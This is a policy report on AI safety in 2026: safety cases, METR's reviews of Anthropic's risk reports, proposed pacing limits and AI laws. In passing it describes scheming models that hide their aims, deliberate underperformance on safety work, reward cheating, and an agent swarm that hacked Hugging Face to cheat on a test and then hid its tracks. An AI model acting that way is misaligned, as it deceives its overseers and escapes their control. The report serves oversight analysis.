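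Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised the statement. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and that Anthropic's share sale raised over $81 billion, the most of any company in history. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they range from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. It quotes Hendrycks directly attacking the argument for staying at the frontier by warning against any company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good".

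The charge that safety pledges were weakened is accurate, and the Center for AI Safety cites the February rewrite as its example. The word "quietly" is unfair to that rewrite, since Anthropic published a long explanation the same day, but it describes the 2024 footnote better. The famous signatories add more publicity than evidence, since most signatories have no inside knowledge of Anthropic's safety work. A few, such as the co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI, have business interests in AI.

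The statement also singles out Anthropic for something that several companies have done. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a general retreat in July, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any developer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, still signed the November statement. The two judgements are compatible because the highest-graded developer can still be unsafe. The organisers say they focused on Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" while taking part in the same race.

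The signatories want the public to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they don't ask the company to restore its promise to pause or to make any other specific commitment. They would have found it hard to agree on one, since they include both accelerationists and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development.

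## Whether developers can show their systems are safe when time is short

Anthropic used to match each level of danger with fixed safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that developers of very capable AI make "a strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies probably couldn't do this in time. He gave them less than a 20% chance of making a convincing case for the first AI that outperforms top human experts, if they build and use it within four years.

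### What a high-assurance case would have to prove

Greenblatt had in mind AI that could replace virtually everyone who does intellectual work. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, something close to this could well arrive before 2028, within the four years he considered. He defines a high-assurance safety case as one that outsiders can audit and that shows the AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests limiting the total risk from everything a company does over its lifetime to 0.25%. He chose this number partly by comparison with ordinary mortality (about 0.2% of Americans under 50 die each year), and he has some sympathy for a looser limit of 1%.

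A developer's case that its system is safe has to cover theft, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. Greenblatt thinks such a case would require SL5, RAND's standard for keeping out the most capable state hackers. He doubts that any company could reach that level within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity. The case also has to cover insiders who might use the AI to seize power.

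The hardest part is ruling out scheming, in which an AI hides aims that its developers would reject. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence because a scheming model would also try to behave well in them. Greenblatt gives only a 15% chance that the model's design, the experiments and its behaviour will all look reassuring. If they did, he might lower his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3%, and the developer would still need to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%.

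The company could try to lower the risk with "control", which means monitoring, restricted access and other measures that limit the damage a scheming AI can do. Greenblatt sees a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction while staying competitive. A tenfold reduction would bring the risk from 3% down to 0.3%, which is still above the limit. A breakthrough in reading a model's internal calculations might let researchers look for hidden aims directly, but he thinks a complete breakthrough of this kind is very unlikely in the time available.

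A company that can't show its systems are safe could stop until it can. Greenblatt expects that this would take many years and that the company would no longer be a serious competitor unless its rivals stopped too. Like Anthropic, he thinks a company that is clearly more responsible than the others usually shouldn't stop, and he expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way about themselves. He thinks companies would probably carry on even at an estimated 5% risk of existential catastrophe per year, which adds up to about 40% over a decade. He expects that some would stop if the risk were above 50%.

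His estimates of the risk of scheming are personal judgements, and he says that such estimates depend heavily on a person's prior beliefs. Someone who thought the reassuring evidence brought the risk down to 0.5% would only need to halve it. But his argument about security doesn't depend on scheming, and he thinks even a case for a 5% risk would probably require SL5. Readers who reject his fears about hidden aims still have to explain how a company in a hurry would protect its model from the world's best spies.

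### Cheap safeguards and "paper safety"

Greenblatt concludes that safety researchers should plan for companies that will accept only small sacrifices and delays. A test designed to complete a safety case is of little use if the company will go ahead whatever the result. It is still useful to compare safeguards to find which gives the most protection for the resources and time it takes, and to gather evidence of danger clear enough to persuade outsiders. A monitoring system that halves the risk of sabotage is worth having even if the remaining risk is ten times what a safety case would allow.

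This advice could become self-fulfilling. If safety researchers tell everyone that companies will adopt only measures that demand little of them, companies can more easily refuse to do more, and a government that might have demanded a full safety case may settle for less. Greenblatt doubted that governments would act strongly enough in a short time, but he didn't say that pressing them for strict rules is a waste of effort.

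Researchers also disagree about whether writing safety cases does any good. One argument for them is that they make the developer responsible for proving that its model is safe and expose hidden assumptions. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding the problem, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times a day. A company that only reports its test results can overlook this gap, while one that has to argue that its model is safe must explain why there are no failures that its tests missed.

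Greenblatt objects that the exercise encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe instead of finding out whether it is. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see the same danger but blame the way AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from other industries. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers there and in aviation start writing the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made over the years before anyone tested it. AI researchers mostly begin once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company was going to do anyway.

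They want developers to ask earlier questions, such as whether to train a model so that it never learns much about biological weapons, or whether to build a more capable design whose reasoning is harder to read. They also think it matters more that careful people are running a system when it is powerful and hard to understand, so they reject the suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak systems.

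This is a convincing account of a good safety case, but following it would make the shortage of time worse. A company that releases a model every few weeks would have to keep a record of each one from before its training until its retirement. The record might save some work at the end, since the evidence would already be there, but it wouldn't make SL5 security easier to achieve.

### A survey of sixteen people

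Anthropic's Risk Reports are the best available test of what a leading developer can show under pressure. Writing them is easier than making Greenblatt's safety case, because Anthropic assesses its present models and rates their risks in words such as "low". In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR concluded in May that the section on automated research did not adequately support this claim.

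Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, so the model couldn't dangerously speed up AI research or any other kind. The model did too well on most of the company's automated tests for them to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes what was wrong with the survey.

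The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

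Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers were reassuring. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly said so. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and saw no reason to think the company had pressed anyone to change their mind. But staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main ways of ruling the threshold "out or in", and one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see". This is close to what Greenblatt feared, since people who set out to show that a model is safe can word their questions in a way that favors that answer.

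METR also had a deeper objection to Anthropic treating the absence of full automation as sufficient. AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people chose only the overall direction. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but outsiders could confirm it only with evidence from after the release. They would have no such evidence for a model that a company uses only internally.

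The review also took time. METR started on March 6 and gave Anthropic its finished versions on April 27, more than seven weeks later. By then Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for two months, and the review does not cover it. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. It didn't, and it removed nothing.)

### A warning threshold at twice the old speed

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April, after readers found the original unclear. Its models cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if the rate of AI progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause.

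The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At double speed, it would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The doubling counts if AI was plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration, even if Anthropic isn't sure that AI was the cause.

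In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

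In Anthropic's example, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, while the threshold requires an 81-fold gain. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two, and METR's later estimate for the company, about twofold, had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

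METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15, the date the August report covers, posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then.

These judgements are compatible because the threshold is supposed to come before the danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of it as "a potential early warning". Anthropic most fears a year in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten billionfold. Because this growth compounds, a company starting from the same ninefold baseline would reach 81-fold in a year at twice the old speed, and a thousandfold at slightly more than three times the old speed. The top of METR's range for Anthropic is also three, so the warning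 may not come very early.

The other way to cross the threshold, replacing the research staff, still looked further off in August. Anthropic tests whether models can find the cause of problems its researchers once had to solve. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, while the company thinks a model that could replace its staff would score about 85%. However, Mowshowitz notes that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were beginning to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within months. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing its development work in general. Greenblatt's prediction was about building models, and withholding a model from the public is a much smaller sacrifice than not building it.

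A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy and becomes subject to its rules about delay, which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic also thinks the whole industry should make something like Greenblatt's safety case at that point, although it promises to do only part of this on its own.

| Source of danger | What Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue | What Anthropic plans to do regardless |
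|---|---|---|
| Attackers, including the most capable states | Neither using the model nor stealing it makes a catastrophe significantly more likely | Ambitious security research, and in-house testers who are better than outside volunteers at finding holes in its safeguards |
| Employees, including the chief executive | Even those with the most access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe | Logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for signs of trouble |
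| The models themselves | They have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves | Systematic tests of how Claude behaves, including study of its internal workings |

The arguments in the middle column are stricter than anything in the February or August reports about automated research. In both reports, Anthropic could still argue that its models weren't capable enough to be dangerous in this way. That argument gets weaker with every new model, and a company that has relied on it must replace it with arguments about security and hidden aims, which Greenblatt considers very difficult. Anthropic had started its planned security projects by April. In August, Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to finishing them all, and that finishing them would not be enough.

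He also takes such thresholds "seriously" but no longer literally. He expects the company to move or otherwise ignore the line if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't. Good decisions then depend on the people in charge, which written commitments were supposed to prevent.

Anthropic gave investors a different account from the one in the August report. In the documents for its share sale, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra noted in the week that METR published its review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, Anthropic was warning investors about a threshold that its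 business requires it to cross. Companies list possible dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording alone doesn't prove that Anthropic had changed its mind since August.

The public learned of METR's doubts 16 weeks after the date they concerned. At double speed, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. If research ran ten times faster, the same delay would cover about three years of progress, and the review would describe models that the company had already replaced. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

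### Whether AI can do the missing safety work

Developers hope that AI will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. A company might then fit ten years of work on security and hidden aims into one. In 2025, Greenblatt made what he called an optimistic estimate of the gain. He supposed that a company would have two years before the first AI that outperforms experts, one with systems that make research labour three times as fast and one with systems that make it ten times as fast. He assumed that half the benefit would be lost to slow adoption, precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. That leaves roughly six extra years of research.

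Six years would help a great deal, but about five of them would come from the tenfold systems. The company would first need good reason to believe those systems weren't sabotaging the safety work, which is a smaller version of the problem it wants them to solve.

AI has since sped up research sooner than Greenblatt expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold. This could also help safety work, but METR's figure is for progress on well-specified tasks, and much safety research is not well specified. Researchers can test a faster training method by running it and looking at the score, but they have no known correct answer to check against when they assess whether a model would betray its developers given the chance.

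People therefore have to check more of the safety work themselves. Suppose that human checking takes up a quarter of a safety project and AI does the other three-quarters ten times faster. The whole project then runs only about three times as fast. If capability research speeds up tenfold, each new generation of models gets less than a third of the safety work that an equal advance used to get. Capability research has human bottlenecks too, which would narrow the gap, but companies have a strong commercial reason to remove them.

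AI may learn to do more of the checking. Redwood Research and Anthropic have launched a Conceptual Reasoning Index, which scores models on arguments that nobody can verify by running a program. The newsletter *Welcome to August 15, 2026* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 and that scores were rising steadily. These results are encouraging about models' ability, but they leave open whether a model will use that ability when the work concerns restrictions on AI.

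A model might, for example, put less effort into safety research than into other work without saying so. A company that measured its AI's research ability on ordinary tasks would then overestimate how much safety work it was getting. Anthropic's August report lists this possibility among eight ways a misaligned model could do serious damage. Mowshowitz expects companies to catch deliberate underperformance over time, but is less confident that they will catch work that is poor because the model lacks motivation. He thinks this already happens to some extent, though probably not enough to be a serious problem yet. Anthropic also writes in its policy that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, people should carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

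Some researchers hope to get around this with a chain of trust. People would thoroughly check one AI system, use it to check a somewhat more capable successor, and repeat this until they reached systems that no human could check directly. Each check would have to be extremely reliable. If every step had an independent 1% chance of letting a bad system through, the chance of at least one failure in ten steps would be almost 10%. To stay within Greenblatt's 0.25% over ten steps, a company could allow only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of failure at each. During an intelligence explosion, it might have to complete several steps within a year.

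Even trustworthy AI systems need chips to do research, so the amount of safety work also depends on how a company divides its compute. If a developer gives 5% of its AI labour to safety, a tenfold speed-up leaves that share unchanged.

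## The developers' own calls to slow down in autumn 2026

Slowing capability research would also give safety researchers more time. Between September and December 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the industry to slow it down. During those months, METR found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. Each company took some steps alone, but by early December they had not agreed on a limit or on who would check that it was followed.

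### Resignations and an essay

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was resigning because he thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). On September 11, Joe Benton, who had left one of the company's safety teams, published his own reasons for leaving. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". By his account, less conscientious people take their place if they stop, but carrying on may mean taking part in enormous harm.

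The next day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his website, asking the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman quickly replied that OpenAI would adopt one of Amodei's proposals and would "have more to share soon". Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", without committing his AI business to anything.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind the September warning about intelligence explosions, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. As MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out, leaving gives researchers the most influence while companies still need them. But a company that loses its most worried staff also loses the people most likely to object when it skips a test. Coxon's resignation doesn't settle whether leaving works. Amodei's essay came only days later, but he gave other reasons for writing it.

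### What Amodei asked for, and from whom

In January, Amodei still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. He already considered AI an existential risk. That month he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings.

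Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI was speeding up the work of building its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face to get secret information that would help them cheat on a test, then hidden their tracks. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment.

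Both developments are reasons to think that carrying on is more dangerous than he had supposed, but they don't make an autocracy more likely to stop. His January objection therefore still needs an answer, which he left to the last stage of his plan.

| Stage | What Amodei proposed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" | Each company, alone if necessary |
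| 2 | American developers coordinate on safety standards, with waivers from antitrust law if they need them | The other developers and the US government |
| 3 | Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that companies in China and elsewhere don't speed up while American ones slow down | Governments, including hostile ones |

Anthropic promised to carry out only the first stage on its own. It planned to give the evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman accepted the same proposal. Anthropic had also promised a pause in 2023, which it withdrew in February. Puel overlooks that promise in calling this the first time a lab has committed itself to measures without waiting for others, but is right that the new steps are modest.

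Evaluators working inside AI companies don't slow development, but they could make the second stage possible, since a company that holds back needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic tested a similar arrangement, but Anthropic's redactions left rivals with little to check. An evaluator's access would help rivals trust each other only if the evaluator could report what it found.

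### A speed limit based on prediction

Companies that agree to slow down also need a way to measure their progress. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Later that month, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic had not named a measure.

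Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Suppose a model processes a line of code that wasn't in its training data and gives the three tokens that come next probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. Their product is 1/16. The perplexity is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor. This means the uncertainty at each step is about the same as in a guess between two and a half equally likely options.

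Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 0.92 in the example. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures OpenAI released, and the other two columns can be calculated from them if OpenAI also uses natural logarithms.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
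| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The steps look small because they apply to a single token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the true text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

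OpenAI has privately tracked perplexity since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that perplexity stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Pachocki thinks many rapid advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

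Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into company policy on November 30. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. They proposed that the limits on how far AI may exceed people could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They also proposed that a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

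Choosing the first number is difficult. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A committee that picked 0.76 in 2023 would not have known that models begin to solve open problems in mathematics at that score. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, so the scale doesn't show how much further the loss can fall. Pachocki himself acknowledges this problem.

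### What a cap would miss

Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer. Kaplan published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but explained why loss would be a poor basis for a limit. His main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which has produced much of the recent progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the comparison he made using OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's capability index.

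| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

These examples are sound, but they come from a period when pretraining barely improved. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little text to test on. If the graph is roughly right, a cap would restrain developers more now than it would have in 2024.

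It is uncertain how much a cap would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how quickly open-weight reasoning models had improved when the perplexity of the underlying model stayed the same. They improved at about half the rate of the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. At half speed, a year of progress would take two years, which would give Amodei the lower end of what he asked for. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it doesn't cover.

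Kaplan worries about that response too, because extra reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Models trained this way can sometimes earn their reward by cheating. Kaplan presents some data suggesting that alignment gets worse with more reinforcement learning, though he calls the evidence only suggestive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, thinks Kaplan takes those alignment scores too seriously but agrees about the danger. A badly designed limit could therefore lead to AI that is slightly weaker but harder to trust.

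Developers could also cheat on the perplexity measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that appears in the test.

A developer could also raise its model's loss more subtly, by training it to predict tabs where the test indents code with spaces. If one in every 50 tokens of the test is an indentation, and the model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 40%, its loss rises by 0.17. A model whose true loss is 0.76 would then score 0.93, worse than GPT-4, though its programs would run just as well.

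Auditors would probably notice something so crude. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes a company might make for honest reasons, such as splitting text into tokens differently or training a model to predict several tokens at once. These also change the score, and it may be unclear whether they count as cheating.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measures: an index of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade the systems that monitor them, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors based in each company would check the results. These measures cover far more of what matters than the cap does, but they are much less precise. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, was imprecise enough for lawyers to dispute at length.

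Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than the amount of computing power used in training. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had needed much less computing power to train than outsiders had assumed. A limit on the computing power used in training would have missed much of their progress.

Larsen and colleagues think a cap on perplexity would be a worse way to slow down than the alternatives but still worth having, because companies could start with it and add other limits later. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that later training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the other limits would have to follow quickly.

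### Why agreement is hard

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so people can compare the shapes of their curves but not the numbers. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI named no outside verifier in either of its November essays. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for every company. Catching cheating would be harder because the third party would have to read the training code and data, the secrets that companies guard most closely from each other.

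A cap also leaves room for hidden progress, because it limits the models that companies train but not their research into better methods. If research continues at its usual rate during a six-month cap, a company can put all the improvements found in that time into its next model when the cap ends or when it decides to break the cap. A spy could also pass them to a company that never agreed to the cap. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. They think a cap is usually still worthwhile because it gives people six more months to prepare, and they would also like to limit research on pretraining methods. An auditor would find a research limit even harder to check than a cap, because a new method may exist only in a few researchers' notes. This matters because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on spotting breaches quickly.

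Competition law is a different kind of obstacle. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and a promise by several companies not to train better models looks a lot like one, whatever its purpose. Amodei's second stage therefore needs the government's help. Altman said in November that the labs had already agreed, under an accord with the White House, to establish safety standards and best practices. That gives the companies a starting point for talks, but agreeing on good practice is a much smaller step than agreeing to stop at a certain level of capability. Pachocki's plan lets each company adopt the common limits individually. Individual promises may be easier to defend in court, but a company that makes one has no assurance that the others will keep theirs.

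If the American companies agreed to stop at a fixed level and the Chinese companies didn't join them, the Chinese companies would reach that level within months at their existing pace. The American companies would then have to choose between losing their lead and ending the agreement. The year or two that Amodei wants is probably longer than the lead allows, so he can't treat talks with China as an optional last stage. Companies that are behind might also slow down somewhat if they depend on copying the leaders, but nobody has shown by how much.

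Developers also have financial reasons not to slow down. When Amodei published his essay, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for stock market listings that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars, ABC News reported, and AI is a big part of the business at Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the day after critics called it "not a safe AI company". Shareholders who paid for fast growth are unlikely to welcome a voluntary delay. Some people had already dismissed the companies' earlier warnings as attempts to create excitement about their products, and an essay about the dangerous power of one's own technology can't by itself prove them wrong.

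Actions that put a developer at a competitive disadvantage are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. Kaplan published Anthropic's twelve days later. This small exchange of secrets between two rivals went better than one would expect from the race models.

Even so, OpenAI has not asked for a halt. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "drives progress" and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They want shared rules partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which suggests they don't expect to hold back alone for long.

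### What had slowed by early December

Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September, after an agent got out of its isolated training environment. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Even so, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra to customers by November 18, and its own curve shows losses falling steeply during 2026.

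Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. If the report is right, the delay was closer to pacing than OpenAI's pause, because it responded to the speed of progress rather than to an accident. Faisal also describes a proposal by Amodei that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before they use it for AI research. The wait would target the feedback loop directly and give testers time before the model starts work on its successor. Outsiders would have trouble checking it because it would happen entirely inside the company.

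Six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei wanted, and researchers can use a delay to improve the methods for the next run. The finding of doubled speed also covers the weeks after his essay, because METR's staff stayed at Anthropic until late October. In an interview published on December 7, Pachocki still told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point".

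## Whether laws and regulators can act in time

Limiting every AI developer would probably require a law, and laws take time to write, pass and put into effect. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Commission could investigate and fine developers. The US Congress had three serious bills pending but had passed none of them.

### The deadlines in state laws

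California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It was the first US law to require transparency about safety plans for the most advanced models, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours from January 1, 2027. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such a fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).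 The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028.

The federal government also has a voluntary scheme. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table shows how much progress AI would make in each of these periods, measured at the pace before AI sped up its own development. The last row comes from the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress.

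| Period | Where it applies | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Incident reports in New York | 6 days | 1 month |
| 15 days | Incident reports in California | 1 month | 5 months |
| 30 days | Voluntary federal review | 2 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | Time between audits in Illinois | 2 years | 10 years |
| 18 months | Wait before most of the SAFE AI Act applies | 3 years | 15 years |

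The reporting deadlines would still be useful if AI progress were ten times faster. In the three days before a regulator heard about an accident, AI would advance as much as it used to in a month, which is less than the delay a company now accepts to test a model properly. The audits would be much less useful, because an auditor who comes once a year would mostly examine records of models the company had already replaced.

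An intelligence explosion could also begin without any accident to report. CSET found that the early transparency laws do not focus on signs of how far companies have automated AI research. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the table while automating the last of its research.

### Three bills before Congress

Congress's work on frontier AI in 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly it reacts. According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had motivated her to support a federal bill. She and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June, and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this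 Summer*). Trahan now has a revised FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte is not formally attached to it. Eight months after Mythos was announced, the drafts had improved but Congress had not passed a law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two that appeared in the first week of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

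| Bill | Sponsors | Before a release | Who tests the models | Limits on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Trahan | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent organisations | No |
| MONITOR | Senator Adam Schiff | Developer needs approval | Independent organisations | No |
| SAFE AI | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Model must meet government standards, and government can block it | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes |

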